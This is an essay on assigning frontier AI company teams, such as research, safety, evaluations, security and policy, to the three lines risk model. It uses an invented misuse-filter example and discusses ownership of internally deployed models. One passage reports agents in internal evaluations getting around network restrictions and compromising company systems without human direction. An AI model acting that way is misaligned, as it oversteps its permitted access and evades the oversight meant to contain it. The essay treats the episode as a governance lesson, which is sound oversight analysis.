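# Mapping frontier AI company teams onto the three lines of defense

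## The three lines model and the teams inside a frontier AI company

The three lines model, still often called by its older name, the three lines of defense, divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation. The first line is the people who build and deliver the product and manage the risks of doing so. The second line is specialists elsewhere in management who help the first line manage those risks and question how well it does so. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of everyone else in the company and answers to the board of directors, not to the chief executive.

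A bank is the simplest example. A loan officer who lends to a property developer has to judge whether the developer will repay. A credit-risk department limits how much the bank may lend to developers in total, and it can tell the officer that his estimate is too optimistic. Some months later, the internal auditors sample the loans, check whether officers kept to the limit and whether the credit-risk department noticed any breaches, and report their findings to the board. The board can believe the auditors because they didn't approve any of the loans.

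Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have teams such as alignment, evaluations, and trust and safety rather than a credit-risk department. It is far from obvious which of these teams own a risk, which are supposed to object, and who would tell the board if the objections had no effect.

### The 2020 model

Most practitioners know the scheme through the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, released in July 2020, describes four actors. The governing body, usually the board in a company, is accountable to shareholders and other stakeholders for overseeing the whole organisation. Management acts to achieve the organisation's objectives, which includes managing risk. Internal audit provides independent assurance, which means that people with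 no stake in the answer tell the board whether risk management works. External assurance providers, such as outside auditors, add to this where the law requires it or where the board or management wants another opinion.

The three lines are divided between two of these actors, with management holding both first-line and second-line roles. First-line roles provide products or services to clients and manage the associated risk. The IIA also counts back-office functions such as human resources and building services as first line. Second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. Challenge means informed questioning of a risk owner's claim that can change the decision. A risk owner is the named person accountable for keeping a given risk within limits. A second-line specialist may concentrate on one objective, such as legal compliance, information security or quality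 assurance, or may cover risk across the whole enterprise. The first line remains responsible for managing risk, however large the second line grows.

Internal audit alone fills the third line. It makes no management decisions. To guard against self-review, it also gives no assurance on any activity for which it is, or recently was, responsible. If a head of audit also runs the compliance programme, the IIA calls for a qualified third party to examine compliance.

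The board delegates responsibility and money to management and decides how much risk the organisation will accept. Management reports back on risk and on planned, actual and expected results. The board also oversees internal audit. It hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and can meet the executive without managers present, though the executive may also report administratively to a senior manager. Management and internal audit cooperate, and neither has authority over the other.

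A team's reporting line is the chain of managers who set its goals, pay and budget. A company may give its chief risk officer, a second-line role, a reporting line directly to the board, and the law requires some financial institutions to do so. But the IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. On this view, independence is a matter of degree, and only internal audit has enough of it to give the board the most objective view available from inside the company.

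The IIA also says in a footnote that the "lines" are roles, not departments, and that their numbering doesn't imply a sequence, since all the roles operate at the same time. A team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles, so a company of forty people can use the model. Because the lines are roles, two companies with very different organisation charts can also both truthfully say they follow it.

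### Where the model came from and what has changed

The origin of the three lines model is unclear. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories of a military, a sporting and a quality-control origin. The earliest documents come from bank supervision. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. Firms seem to have been using the approach before it was documented. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells risk-management software, the British regulator remarked in 2003 that many firms had already adopted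 it.

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 made the model popular. Widespread failures of risk management had helped to cause the crisis. Regulators responded by paying more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and then by recommending the three lines model. In 2010, the European federations of risk managers and internal auditors included the model, with a diagram, in joint guidance on a European company-law directive. The IIA adapted their version for a position paper in January 2013, and the IIA's international reach spread the model well beyond Europe and banking. The Basel Committee referred to the three lines in its 2015 governance principles for banks.

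Compliance Week's *IIA's 'Three Lines of Defense' updated to stress collaboration* describes a 2013 version in which each line reported to senior management, which the diagram showed as separate from the first two lines. The IIA opened a review in January 2019 and collected comments from more than 2,000 practitioners. Its follow-up paper of December 2020, *The Three Lines Model*, lists the critics' objections. They said the word "lines" suggested silos and a sequence in which each line hands over to the next. They also objected that the diagram placed the board above the lines as if it were not involved, and that "defense" reduced the auditors' job to stopping bad things from happening.

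The 2020 version of the model put first-line and second-line roles together under management, drew arrows in both directions between the board and everyone who reports to it, set out six principles, and dropped "defense" from the name. IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The IIA kept the numbering because it was familiar.

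The Compliance & Ethics Blog's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* records a more specific complaint from one of the people who had submitted comments. The 2013 model put the entire compliance function in the second line, although US sentencing guidelines and Justice Department guidance describe the compliance officer as a member of senior management. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake, because they have several departments whose names suggest oversight.

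On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a statement of position. According to the summary on the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the new text is addressed mainly to the board and puts more weight on accountability and on coordination among the lines. It still calls for safeguards when a head of audit takes on second-line duties. The roles have hardly changed. Writing for the advisory firm CRI, Mims (2026) found the core structure intact in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, and Protecht judged the text not materially different from that of 2020. The new material is mostly about "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance functions coordinate their reporting and share information. A passage of the statement that appears in the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) describes this as valuable but "not a structural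 requirement".

Protecht is more critical of a companion statement on enterprise risk management, published on the same date, which gives auditors a part in many activities that second-line risk teams usually perform. Auditors wrote both papers, and a less charitable reader might suspect them of trying to expand their own role. This possible conflict of interest is relevant whenever the IIA describes internal audit as indispensable, but it does little to weaken the definitions of the roles.

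### How many organisations use it, and whether it works

Surveys of internal auditors find that most of their organisations use the model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who answered the question said that their organisation followed it. That figure excludes people who had never heard of the model. In 2021, 88% of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said that they had implemented it, and the share was 96% among financial institutions. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports that 72% of 3,235 respondents to a survey from September to November 2025 said that their organisation used the model to define roles between the second and third lines.

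These figures do not show a trend, because the three groups of researchers asked different people different questions. The institute's own foundation ran the 2025 survey with the advisory firm Baker Tilly and the audit-software company Wolters Kluwer TeamMate, and the respondents were internal audit and risk professionals. Companies with neither auditors nor risk managers were left out, so the share among all companies is presumably smaller. A yes answer is also weak evidence of how a company runs. In the same survey, 32% said that their head of internal audit oversaw or had responsibilities in at least one second-line function, which is the mixing that calls for safeguards.

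Technology companies were the exception when Schuett looked in 2022. He found no mention of the three lines model in big technology companies' SEC filings or other publications, although all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. Medium-sized AI laboratories, in which he included OpenAI and DeepMind, did not appear to have adopted the model either.

There is little evidence on whether the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett searched for studies of whether it brings risks down to an acceptable level, keeps management and the board aware of the important ones, and secures compliance with regulation, and he found none of high quality. Existing research covers only parts of the model. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units, and managers of the audited units perceived a larger decline in risk. Other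 studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud detection. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that closer adherence to first-line and second-line practices was associated with better financial performance, but this does not show that people outside the companies were safer.

Past scandals at companies that used the three lines model are weak evidence against it, and its lasting popularity is weak evidence for it. Schuett discounts both because the companies may have implemented the model badly and its popularity may be habit. He also suggests why nobody has settled whether the model works. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to different structures, and the model is so flexible that implementations are hard to compare, a point he credits to GPT-3 in a footnote. Scholars may also prefer to study financial results because practitioners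 care about those.

Schuett cites four weaknesses of the three lines model that Arndorfer and Minto (2015) identified in their work on financial institutions. Companies have tended to reward first-line staff for profit over caution. Second-line staff are too close to the profit-seekers and come to share their appetite for risk, and they often lack the skill to challenge the first line. The quality of internal audit depends on the individuals in it. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) add that the model may create a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Zhivitskaya (2015) also notes that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

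Schuett thinks these shortcomings are real but not reasons to abandon the model. That seems fair for banks, but the objections about skill and information are probably more serious at an AI company, where the people best able to judge a claim about a new AI model tend to be those who trained it. Some writers have proposed adding regulators and external auditors as a fourth line, or using five "lines of assurance", but neither version is nearly as popular as the original.

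### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

Schuett, who in 2022 was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote his article because AI companies had no detailed proposal to follow. The consultancy PwC had discussed the model briefly in a blog post. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, had suggested in a playbook that organisations adopt it or something similar, but did not specify how. Schuett's article circulated as a preprint in 2022, and a revised version appeared in a journal issue in 2025. It examines how organisations that develop and deploy AI could implement the three lines, and to what extent doing so would reduce risks from AI.

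He considered only medium-sized research laboratories and big technology companies that build state-of-the-art systems, not hardware makers or universities. He discussed who in a company should be responsible for identifying and measuring risks, but not how they should do it. He was more concerned with harm to individuals, groups and society than with lawsuits or bad publicity for the company.

The proposal centres on a sample organisation chart of an AI company, with equivalent responsibilities for each of the three lines. The first line consists of operational managers, from the leads of single research projects or products up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Risk management, legal and compliance staff make up most of the second line, and an internal audit team is the third. Schuett was wary of giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance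 teams because, in his experience, they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

He argues that the scheme could expose gaps in coverage, as when two teams each assume the other is watching a particular risk. It could also catch practices that seem sound in theory but fail in use. And it could give the board an ally inside the company, because non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information.

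Schuett raises objections to each part of his argument and answers them with varying success. One objection is that gaps are rare. He replies that a public database of AI incidents contains several cases classed as moderate or severe, but admits that there is no public data on how many of them came from gaps in coverage. Companies might also object that they already test their most advanced models thoroughly before release. He is unwilling to rely on that, and he doubts that anyone at these companies has the main job of checking whether risk management works and is independent enough from management to do it. An external auditor could also inform the board, but would lack context, might never see sensitive research and would see the company's work only at certain points in time. He rates most other benefits, such as a better reputation, easier hiring or cheaper borrowing, as small.

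He acknowledges that the whole discussion is theoretical and often rests on judgements of plausibility because robust evidence is lacking. Two of his three arguments, the ones about ineffective practices and about the board, rely almost entirely on internal audit, which is also the only line with a body of research behind it, though a modest one. The second line has much less support from either his arguments or the research, yet a frontier developer's safety teams would seem at first sight to belong there.

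### What the teams do

Titles and boundaries differ from one company to the next, and reorganisations are frequent, but seven kinds of team recur.

Research teams design and train the models. They choose the data, architecture and training methods, carry out the long, expensive training runs, and then train each new model further so that it follows instructions instead of only predicting text.

Product teams turn a model into something people can use, such as a chat application, a coding tool or an interface through which other companies build software. They decide on features, work towards launch dates and hear from customers when something breaks.

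Alignment teams try to make models do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Some of this work is long-range research, such as studying how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, or how to find signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Other work goes straight into the next release, such as developing training methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

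Evaluations teams measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They build tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and run them during development and before release. Some companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. At these companies, the test results help determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

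Trust and safety teams deal with misuse by users. They apply the company's usage rules, run automated filters that flag or block harmful requests, and investigate and close suspicious accounts. Some of the work is urgent and unpleasant, such as reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

Frontier AI companies use "policy" for two different jobs. Public policy staff talk to legislators and regulators and explain to colleagues what a coming law will require. Other policy staff write the company's own rules, including what customers may do with a model, how the model should handle sensitive subjects and, at some companies, what has to happen when a model reaches a capability threshold.

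Security teams protect the company's computers, accounts and secrets. The most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Security staff decide who has access to what, watch for intruders and disloyal insiders, and attack the company's own defences to find weaknesses. As companies let models write and run code on internal systems, the same staff increasingly have to monitor the models too.

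## Deciding which line a piece of work belongs to

A security team does not fit in a single line. The same people may keep intruders off the servers, write the access rules that researchers have to follow, and check each quarter whether the researchers follow them. Guarding the servers is first-line work because the team is running a safeguard. Writing rules for other people and checking whether they follow them is second-line work.

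A more reliable procedure is to list each team's activities, assign each one to a line, and only then decide what to call the team.

### Why activities come before teams

The IIA defines its lines as roles, so it lets management and the board choose whether to blend or separate the first two. It has also stopped naming departments. Norman Marks writes in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the 2013 version gave six examples of second-line functions: financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance. In 2020 the IIA replaced them with a list of objectives that second-line roles might focus on, and the 2026 statement gives no examples.

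Marks, a longstanding critic of the model, regrets the change. The new definition of the second line (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) seems to him to cover almost everyone. Information security designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, but it also advises and challenges. Finance does both kinds of work too. He suggests that a financial analyst who calculates return on investment is hardly different in principle from a risk manager who supplies information on risk. He also asks what board or executive decision the model would change. His history is slightly off, since the IIA used nearly the same four words in 2020, but his objection is a good one. "Support" describes much of the company, so a usable test has to rest on something narrower.

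Others value the model's vagueness. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and general counsel, told the IIA in March 2026 that the model had been useful because it describes functional roles without prescribing structures. It asked the IIA to say plainly that the model is not a benchmark or an auditing checklist. It also warned that overlapping responsibilities can leave roles unclear and lead people to review their own work. For that reason, it said, a company should weigh each overlap on its merits and not treat it as normal.

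To place a test in one of the three lines, one has to know whose work it examines and who will act on the result. Words such as "testing" and "monitoring" aren't enough, because similar activities appear in more than one line. As Mims summarises the 2026 statement, first-line staff monitor their own performance, and second-line staff monitor too. The IIA lists testing and analysis among second-line roles, but mentions in a footnote that some organisations recognise further third-line roles such as inspection, investigation and evaluation.

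*How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025), from the security research firm IANS, recommends sorting people instead of activities, assigning staff to lines by the rhythm at which they naturally work. It also recasts the second line as a translation and consultation service between the other two lines and senior management. This may well improve meetings, but knowing how staff naturally work doesn't help a board find out who accepted a particular risk.

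### The four questions

Each entry in the list of activities should name an action, such as "chooses the score above which the filter blocks a request", rather than a topic, such as "biosecurity". An entry is probably too broad if two teams would both claim it. Records of the last few launches are a better source than job descriptions, because they show who signed, who objected and who repaired what, while job descriptions show only what a team hoped to do.

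For each activity on the list, there are four things to ask:

- Who creates the risk, or runs the safeguard against it?
- Who can accept the risk that remains, or stop the launch?
- Who sets the standard and questions the result?
- Who tells the board whether it all works?

People who train a model, release it or connect it to other software create risk, and their work is first line. Running safeguards is also first line rather than second, even though its purpose is protective, because the IIA counts establishing and maintaining controls among the first line's duties.

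Setting a standard and questioning the result are second-line activities, provided that somebody has to respond to the questions. A researcher's critical memo does not count as a challenge if no decision-maker has to read it. Marks objects that risk functions may recommend policies and standards, but that management, and often the board, has to approve them. That is usually true, but the test still works if "setting" a standard means drafting it, keeping it up to date and interpreting it in disputed cases, while someone with more authority adopts it.

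A chief risk officer belongs to management even if she reports to the board every month, so she cannot give it assurance. Neither can anyone else who set the standard or approved the launch. In *Unpicking the Three Lines*, the accountants' body ICAEW distinguishes the third line from the second by the auditors' independence and professional standards. It allows that auditors may sometimes check compliance with a standard, or advise on what the standard should be, if the right safeguards are in place.

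### The power to decide

When the answers conflict, the deciding factor should usually be who has the power to accept the risk. In Protecht's summary, the first line makes decisions, the second line improves their quality, and the third line gives assurance over how the company makes them.

Schuett applies the same criterion to lawyers. In his proposal for AI companies, a legal and compliance team is first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. It is second line if it has no power to decide and only supports the first line, for example by writing legal opinions. The team's name and the lawyers' training don't affect the classification. The criterion also answers Marks's question about the analyst and the risk manager. Neither accepts the risk, so neither owns it. Whether they are second line depends on whether their job includes challenging the person who accepts it.

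The criterion is hard to apply to teams with a veto. Many companies let a safety or legal team block a launch, and blocking a launch is a decision. But a veto doesn't necessarily put a team in the first line. Bank risk departments set limits that bind loan officers, and they are still second line.

A team that can only refuse a launch or refer it upwards has not accepted any risk, because somebody else still has to want the launch, judge that the remaining danger is tolerable and answer for it afterwards. But if the safety team's approval becomes the decision, and colleagues treat its signature as proof that nothing more needs thinking about, the safety team owns the risk, regardless of its place on the organisation chart.

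The lines blur easily. Banking Vision's article on the three lines model describes a case in which the first line relied increasingly on approvals. By the time the internal auditors planned a review, the second line had taken over operational controls, and the first line no longer saw itself as fully responsible for the quality of its data. Implementation, monitoring and auditing were no longer clearly separate. The people involved held a workshop to reassign the work, activity by activity. The specialist departments took back data collection and the initial checks. Compliance kept the standards, spot checks and the reporting of shortcomings, and internal audit was to examine the whole system later.

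A company can guard against this by having the risk owner sign first, with a written explanation of why the launch is acceptable. The second line then responds to that explanation.

### How the US bank regulator draws the boundary

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had to define the boundary in terms that banks couldn't easily evade. Its 2014 guidelines for large banks, known as "heightened standards", define a "front line unit" by what it does (OCC, 2023). The term covers any organisational unit, "or function thereof", that meets two conditions. It must be accountable for one of eight kinds of risk (credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance, strategic or reputation risk). It must also do at least one of three things: try to earn revenue or cut expenses, give operational support for delivering products and services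 to customers, or provide technology services to other units covered by the guidelines.

A unit can therefore be front line without dealing with customers or earning revenue. On the same reasoning, the engineers who run an AI developer's computing clusters would belong to the first line along with the product managers. The words "or function thereof" also let a supervisor treat only part of a department as front line.

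The OCC ordinarily doesn't count units that provide legal services as front line, whereas Schuett would want to know what the lawyers decide. The word "ordinarily" leaves some room for a legal department that runs part of the business. Schuett's rule still suits an AI company better, because lawyers there may well approve a launch, and an exemption based on the name of the service would hide that.

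For second-line work, the OCC sets requirements for reporting structure as well as activity, and asks for much more than the IIA does. It calls the second line independent risk management and defines it as an organisational unit with responsibility for identifying, measuring, monitoring or controlling aggregate risks. Unlike the first-line definition, this one omits the phrase "or function thereof", so second-line work in a large American bank needs its own department, while first-line work can be done within any department. The board or its risk committee approves the risk framework, approves the hiring, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, and gives that person unrestricted access. No front-line executive may oversee the unit.

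On December 23, 2025, the OCC proposed raising the guidelines' threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, and asked for comments on other possible revisions (OCC, 2025). According to American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks*, this would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. The OCC considers the guidelines too burdensome for midsize banks, though it expects the banks it releases to design their own risk frameworks. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, still included the guidelines when it last checked for updates on August 24, 2026. The proposal is about regulatory burden, and it gives an AI company no reason to doubt the guidelines' definition of a front line unit.

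The definition has a gap for an AI company because all eight kinds of risk are risks to the bank. Harm to the public enters only indirectly, through compliance or reputation, so a developer using the definition would have to add a ninth category for it.

### An invented example: a filter against biological misuse

The company in this example and its figures are invented. It sells access to a general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To prevent this, the company builds a filter, a smaller model that reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Making and running the filter involves at least eight activities, which the company has assigned to six groups of people.

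| Activity | Who does it | Line | What decides the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard: what the filter must stop and how much it may miss | Risk office | Second | Sets the limit, but doesn't build or run the filter |
| Collect examples and train the filter | Safeguards engineers | First | Build the safeguard |
| Test the filter before handing it over | Safeguards engineers | First | Check their own work |
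| Run the filter and choose the score at which it blocks a request | Product engineers | First | Operate the safeguard |
| Exempt a vaccine laboratory from the filter | Biosecurity specialist in the policy team | First | Accepts a risk on the company's behalf |
| Attack the filter with new methods and report what gets through | Testers in the risk office | Second | Question a claim, but cannot launch or grant a waiver |
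| Approve the launch with known weaknesses | Head of product, or the chief executive if the filter misses the standard | First | Accepts the remaining risk |
| Check whether the tests took place and whether objections reached the person deciding | Internal audit | Third | Reports to the board and had no part in the rest |

The exemption is the entry that people are most likely to get wrong. When the specialist lets a laboratory ask about dangerous viruses without the filter, she alone decides that this customer is safe enough, so she is acting as a first-line risk owner. She looks like a second-line adviser because she is a biologist in a policy team and spends most of her week drafting rules. The company could move the decision to the head of product and let her advise, or it could leave the decision with her, record it as first-line work, and have the risk office review a sample of her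 exemptions. Either would do, but she shouldn't review the sample herself.

Suppose the standard requires the filter to stop 95 of every 100 attacks. It stops 97 in the engineers' own test, but 88 when the risk office's testers write new attacks. Both results may be honest, because the engineers had trained the filter on attacks much like the ones in their test. Under this company's rules, the head of product can delay, order repairs or ask the chief executive for a waiver, but cannot waive the standard himself. The risk office can neither launch nor cancel the product. If the chief executive grants the waiver against the risk office's advice, the office tells the board.

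The OCC expects a bank's independent risk management to inform the chief executive and the board of significant instances where its assessment of a risk differs from a front line unit's. If its assessment differs from the chief executive's, it should report the disagreement to the board or the board's risk committee. Authority to accept the risk passes up the management chain, from the head of product to the chief executive, and never to the risk office.

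Small changes in who does what would alter the table. If the testers fix the holes they find, that is first-line work, and they will be judging their own fixes in the next round. To avoid this, they could hand the fixes to the engineers, or a different tester could take the next round. If the risk office starts choosing the score at which the filter blocks requests, it will be running the safeguard, because it will be weighing missed attacks against annoyed customers. Nobody outside the risk office will then be left to question the choice.

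Labelling the teams only becomes useful at this stage. The safeguards engineers are entirely first line. The risk office is second line as long as it keeps to its two activities. The policy team is mixed, and its label should include a note about the exemptions. A mixed team is a concern only when someone in it judges their own work.

### Embedded risk teams

If the people who attack the filter worked for the head of product instead, they would be what banks call "line 1B", a risk team inside the first line that helps the business, "line 1A", manage its own risks. In a bank, such a team might keep the list of known risks for a trading desk, test the desk's controls and prepare evidence for the second line.

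A risk team inside the business knows the work and can object while a design is still easy to change. It also leaves responsibility with the business, which can no longer say that risk is another department's concern. For a filter that engineers retrain every few weeks, a tester who works near them is probably more useful than a quarterly review by people who have to ask what has changed.

The dispute is over how the extra layer affects everyone else. Line 1A may come to treat 1B as the owner of the risk, much as the bank in the data-quality case relied on its approvals. The second line may accept 1B's tests and stop running its own. The board may hear that two teams have checked the filter when both report to the executive who wants to launch it.

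Internal auditors have much the same disagreement about blended roles in general, and the Chartered IIA, the British professional body, has published both views. *New lines* describes risk management as roles and relationships that a company may combine or separate, and argues that talk of "crossing" or "blurring" a line has too often been an excuse for keeping departments apart. *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence* warns that blended roles can leave people uncertain about who is responsible for what.

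The OCC's rules mostly settle which line an embedded team belongs to. A front line unit may carry out its duties alone or with another unit whose purpose is to assist it, so the rules allow a 1B team. But no front-line executive may oversee independent risk management. A team that reports to the head of product is therefore first line, however sceptical and expert its members are. An embedded team makes responsibility clearer when the company counts it as first line and keeps a separate team to question it. If the company presents the embedded team as its second line, the second-line role is unfilled and the company's chart obscures the gap.

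### The four responsibilities in the EU code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides the work in nearly the same way. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories commit to defining four responsibilities for these risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

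The code also describes a division of responsibilities that counts as fulfilling this commitment, with less demanding terms for small companies. Oversight goes to a board committee or another independent body. Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as a head of research or a head of product, and they assign parts of it to the managers below them. Support and monitoring go to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development. Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or an equivalent body and uses outside assessors where appropriate.

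Ownership corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third. Oversight corresponds to the board, which the IIA does not number as a line, though it concedes in a footnote that the board's roles logically form one too. So a company that has used the four questions to place its activities has done most of what this part of the code requires.

The match is looser on who assesses risk. The code lists carrying out risk assessments under support and monitoring. Schuett has the first line identify risks and estimate how likely and how serious they are, with expert help from the second. The OCC wants front line units to assess the risks of their own activities continuously, and independent risk management to make its own assessment of the bank's aggregate risks. The OCC's version seems the safest of the three, because if only the risk office assesses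 the filter, the head of product has no view of his own to defend and the risk office has nothing to challenge. In the example, the gap between 97 and 88 came to light because two groups had each made their own measurements.

The code is also stricter than the IIA about separation, but only at the executive level. The executive in charge of support and monitoring may not run research or product development, whereas the IIA would let one person do both. Below that executive, signatories still have to decide who does what.

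### Why reporting lines and skills also matter

A company can assign all eight activities to the correct lines and still release a bad filter. The weaknesses Arndorfer and Minto found at banks all concern people who held the right role but performed it badly.

The head of product, who sits in the first line, is the right owner of the launch decision because he controls the product and will answer for it. But if his bonus depends on the launch date, he is likely to find 88 out of 100 good enough. Moving the decision to the risk office would make that office the owner and put it under the same pressure. It makes more sense to change what the company pays him for. The OCC takes this approach, requiring front line units to run pay and performance programmes that meet its guidelines.

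When the second line is too close to the people seeking profit, whom a team reports to matters as much as what it does. Two testers may attack the same filter in the same way and write the same report, but if the head of product sets one tester's salary, her score may change from 88 to 93 after a conversation about which attacks are realistic, even if nobody lies. The OCC's rules on pay and removal protect the chief risk executive, who heads the unit, and leave it to that executive to protect the testers.

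Missing expertise is harder to fix, because getting it can compromise the risk office's independence. A risk office with no biologist and no machine-learning engineer can see that 88 is less than 95, but it can't tell whether the attacks were realistic or whether the proposed repair will work. It could borrow the people who built the filter, but they would be judging their own work. It could hire specialists away from that team, which is expensive. It could also rotate engineers through the office for a year or two, provided nobody reviews a system they recently worked on. The IIA already applies that condition to auditors, and it would transfer easily. I doubt rotation would work at a company where only four people understand the filter.

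Auditors can lack expertise too. An auditor who knows banking but not AI could confirm that the tests took place on the right dates, that the reports reached the head of product and that the signatures are genuine, but miss that the attacks used in the tests were too easy. Schuett describes AI-specific internal auditing as a profession in its infancy. A company can partly make up for this by hiring outside experts. The OCC, for example, lets an external party carry out the annual independent assessment of a bank's risk framework, alone or with internal audit.

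Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of defense, made up of regulators and external auditors. This was a modest step for banks, which examiners already visited. To add a fourth line, an AI company has to find outsiders who understand its models and give them enough access to be useful.

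## Placing research, product, security, trust and safety, and policy teams

Research and product teams are the easiest to place. They belong in the first line because they create most of the company's risks. It is harder to say who on these teams is accountable for each risk.

### The chain of owners in research and product

In Schuett's proposal, ownership runs up a chain of managers. At a big technology company, the chain starts with the manager in charge of a single AI product or, if the AI is only one component of a product, with whoever leads the work on that component. His example is WaveNet, a speech-generating model inside Google's voice assistant, where the chain would start with the model's research lead. At a smaller research laboratory, it starts with the senior researcher who runs a project. Managers with a wider area, such as gaming products or reinforcement learning, come next.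 An executive responsible for product development or research, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer, is at the top.

Schuett accepts that two or more executives could share the top role but thinks this is often inadvisable, mainly because it dilutes responsibility. If a chief scientist and a head of product both own the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, each can assume that the other has dealt with it. This is a danger at a frontier developer, where a model can go from research project to product in three months.

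The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is less strict about this and allows several executives, such as a head of research and a head of product, to be owners. A company could follow the code and still keep most of what Schuett wants by giving each model one executive owner at a time and recording the date it passes from research to product.

Managers at the lower end of the chain matter as much as those at the top because they know what is happening. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, similarly concluded from discussions with practitioners that the decision-makers closest to where a non-financial risk arises should own it, with expert challenge from the second line. Such risks include failures of technology, governance and conduct. This conclusion is based on professional experience rather than measured results, but it comes from an industry that has tried the alternatives.

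The chain is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to WaveNet, because the same model may power a chat application, a coding tool and an interface for other companies. A sensible extension of Schuett's rule is that the model's lead owns the risks from what the model can do in any product, such as explain how to culture a virus, and each product manager owns the risks from what the product adds. If the manager of the coding tool lets the model run commands without asking the user, she owns the risk of doing so. She also needs to know whether the model's lead, in judging the model safe, assumed that a person would approve each command.

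### Who owns a model that the company hasn't released

A product manager usually takes charge of a model when the company prepares to sell it, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months. Suppose a research lead finishes training a coding model in March and starts on its successor. In April, 300 engineers begin using the model to write and run code on the company's servers. In June, a product manager starts preparing the launch. If the model deletes a database in May, there is no product manager yet, the research lead can say he only trained the model, and the engineers can say they assumed somebody had approved it.

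In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They propose that developers disclose information about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The identity of the risk owner would fit under governance.

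AI developers mainly face legal obligations when they release a system externally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the rules for drug companies, which must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. A company that appoints owners to meet legal deadlines will therefore appoint them late. The EU code goes further than most rules, since its signatories commit to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or using it, as well as before they sell it. But the timing of the main report to the regulator still depends on when the model goes on the market.

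Models can harm outsiders well before that moment. Between May and July 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode from a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel. The delay illustrates the purpose of an owner, who would have had the job of asking in May where the traffic came from. It doesn't prove that unclear ownership was to blame, since an owner might have missed the significance too.

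Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release all but inevitable. They want a company to record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The decision owner has to be a person rather than a committee or a job title, so that someone can explain the decision afterwards.

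Recording every decision at this level would give research leads too much paperwork, and people who expect blame may write defensively. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the defensive writing better than the paperwork. They say that naming a person keeps decisions from getting lost in committees, and that a later review should judge the decision on what people knew and how they treated the objections, so it would not fault a reasonable decision that turned out badly. To limit the paperwork, a company could have research leads record the choices made within their own projects and send only those that affect other teams or outsiders up to an executive.

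*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, proposes two new bodies. An internal deployment team of technical and governance staff would supervise internal use and report on it. An overseeing board, which could consist of independent experts from outside the company, would make the final decisions based on those reports. This would settle who decides. But a board that makes the final decision has accepted the risk, which is the first line's job, and outside experts who meet occasionally are far from the work that creates the risk. The research executive might also come to think that the board's approval ends his own responsibility. It would be better for the executive to first sign a statement of why internal use is acceptable, and for the board then to have the power to refuse.

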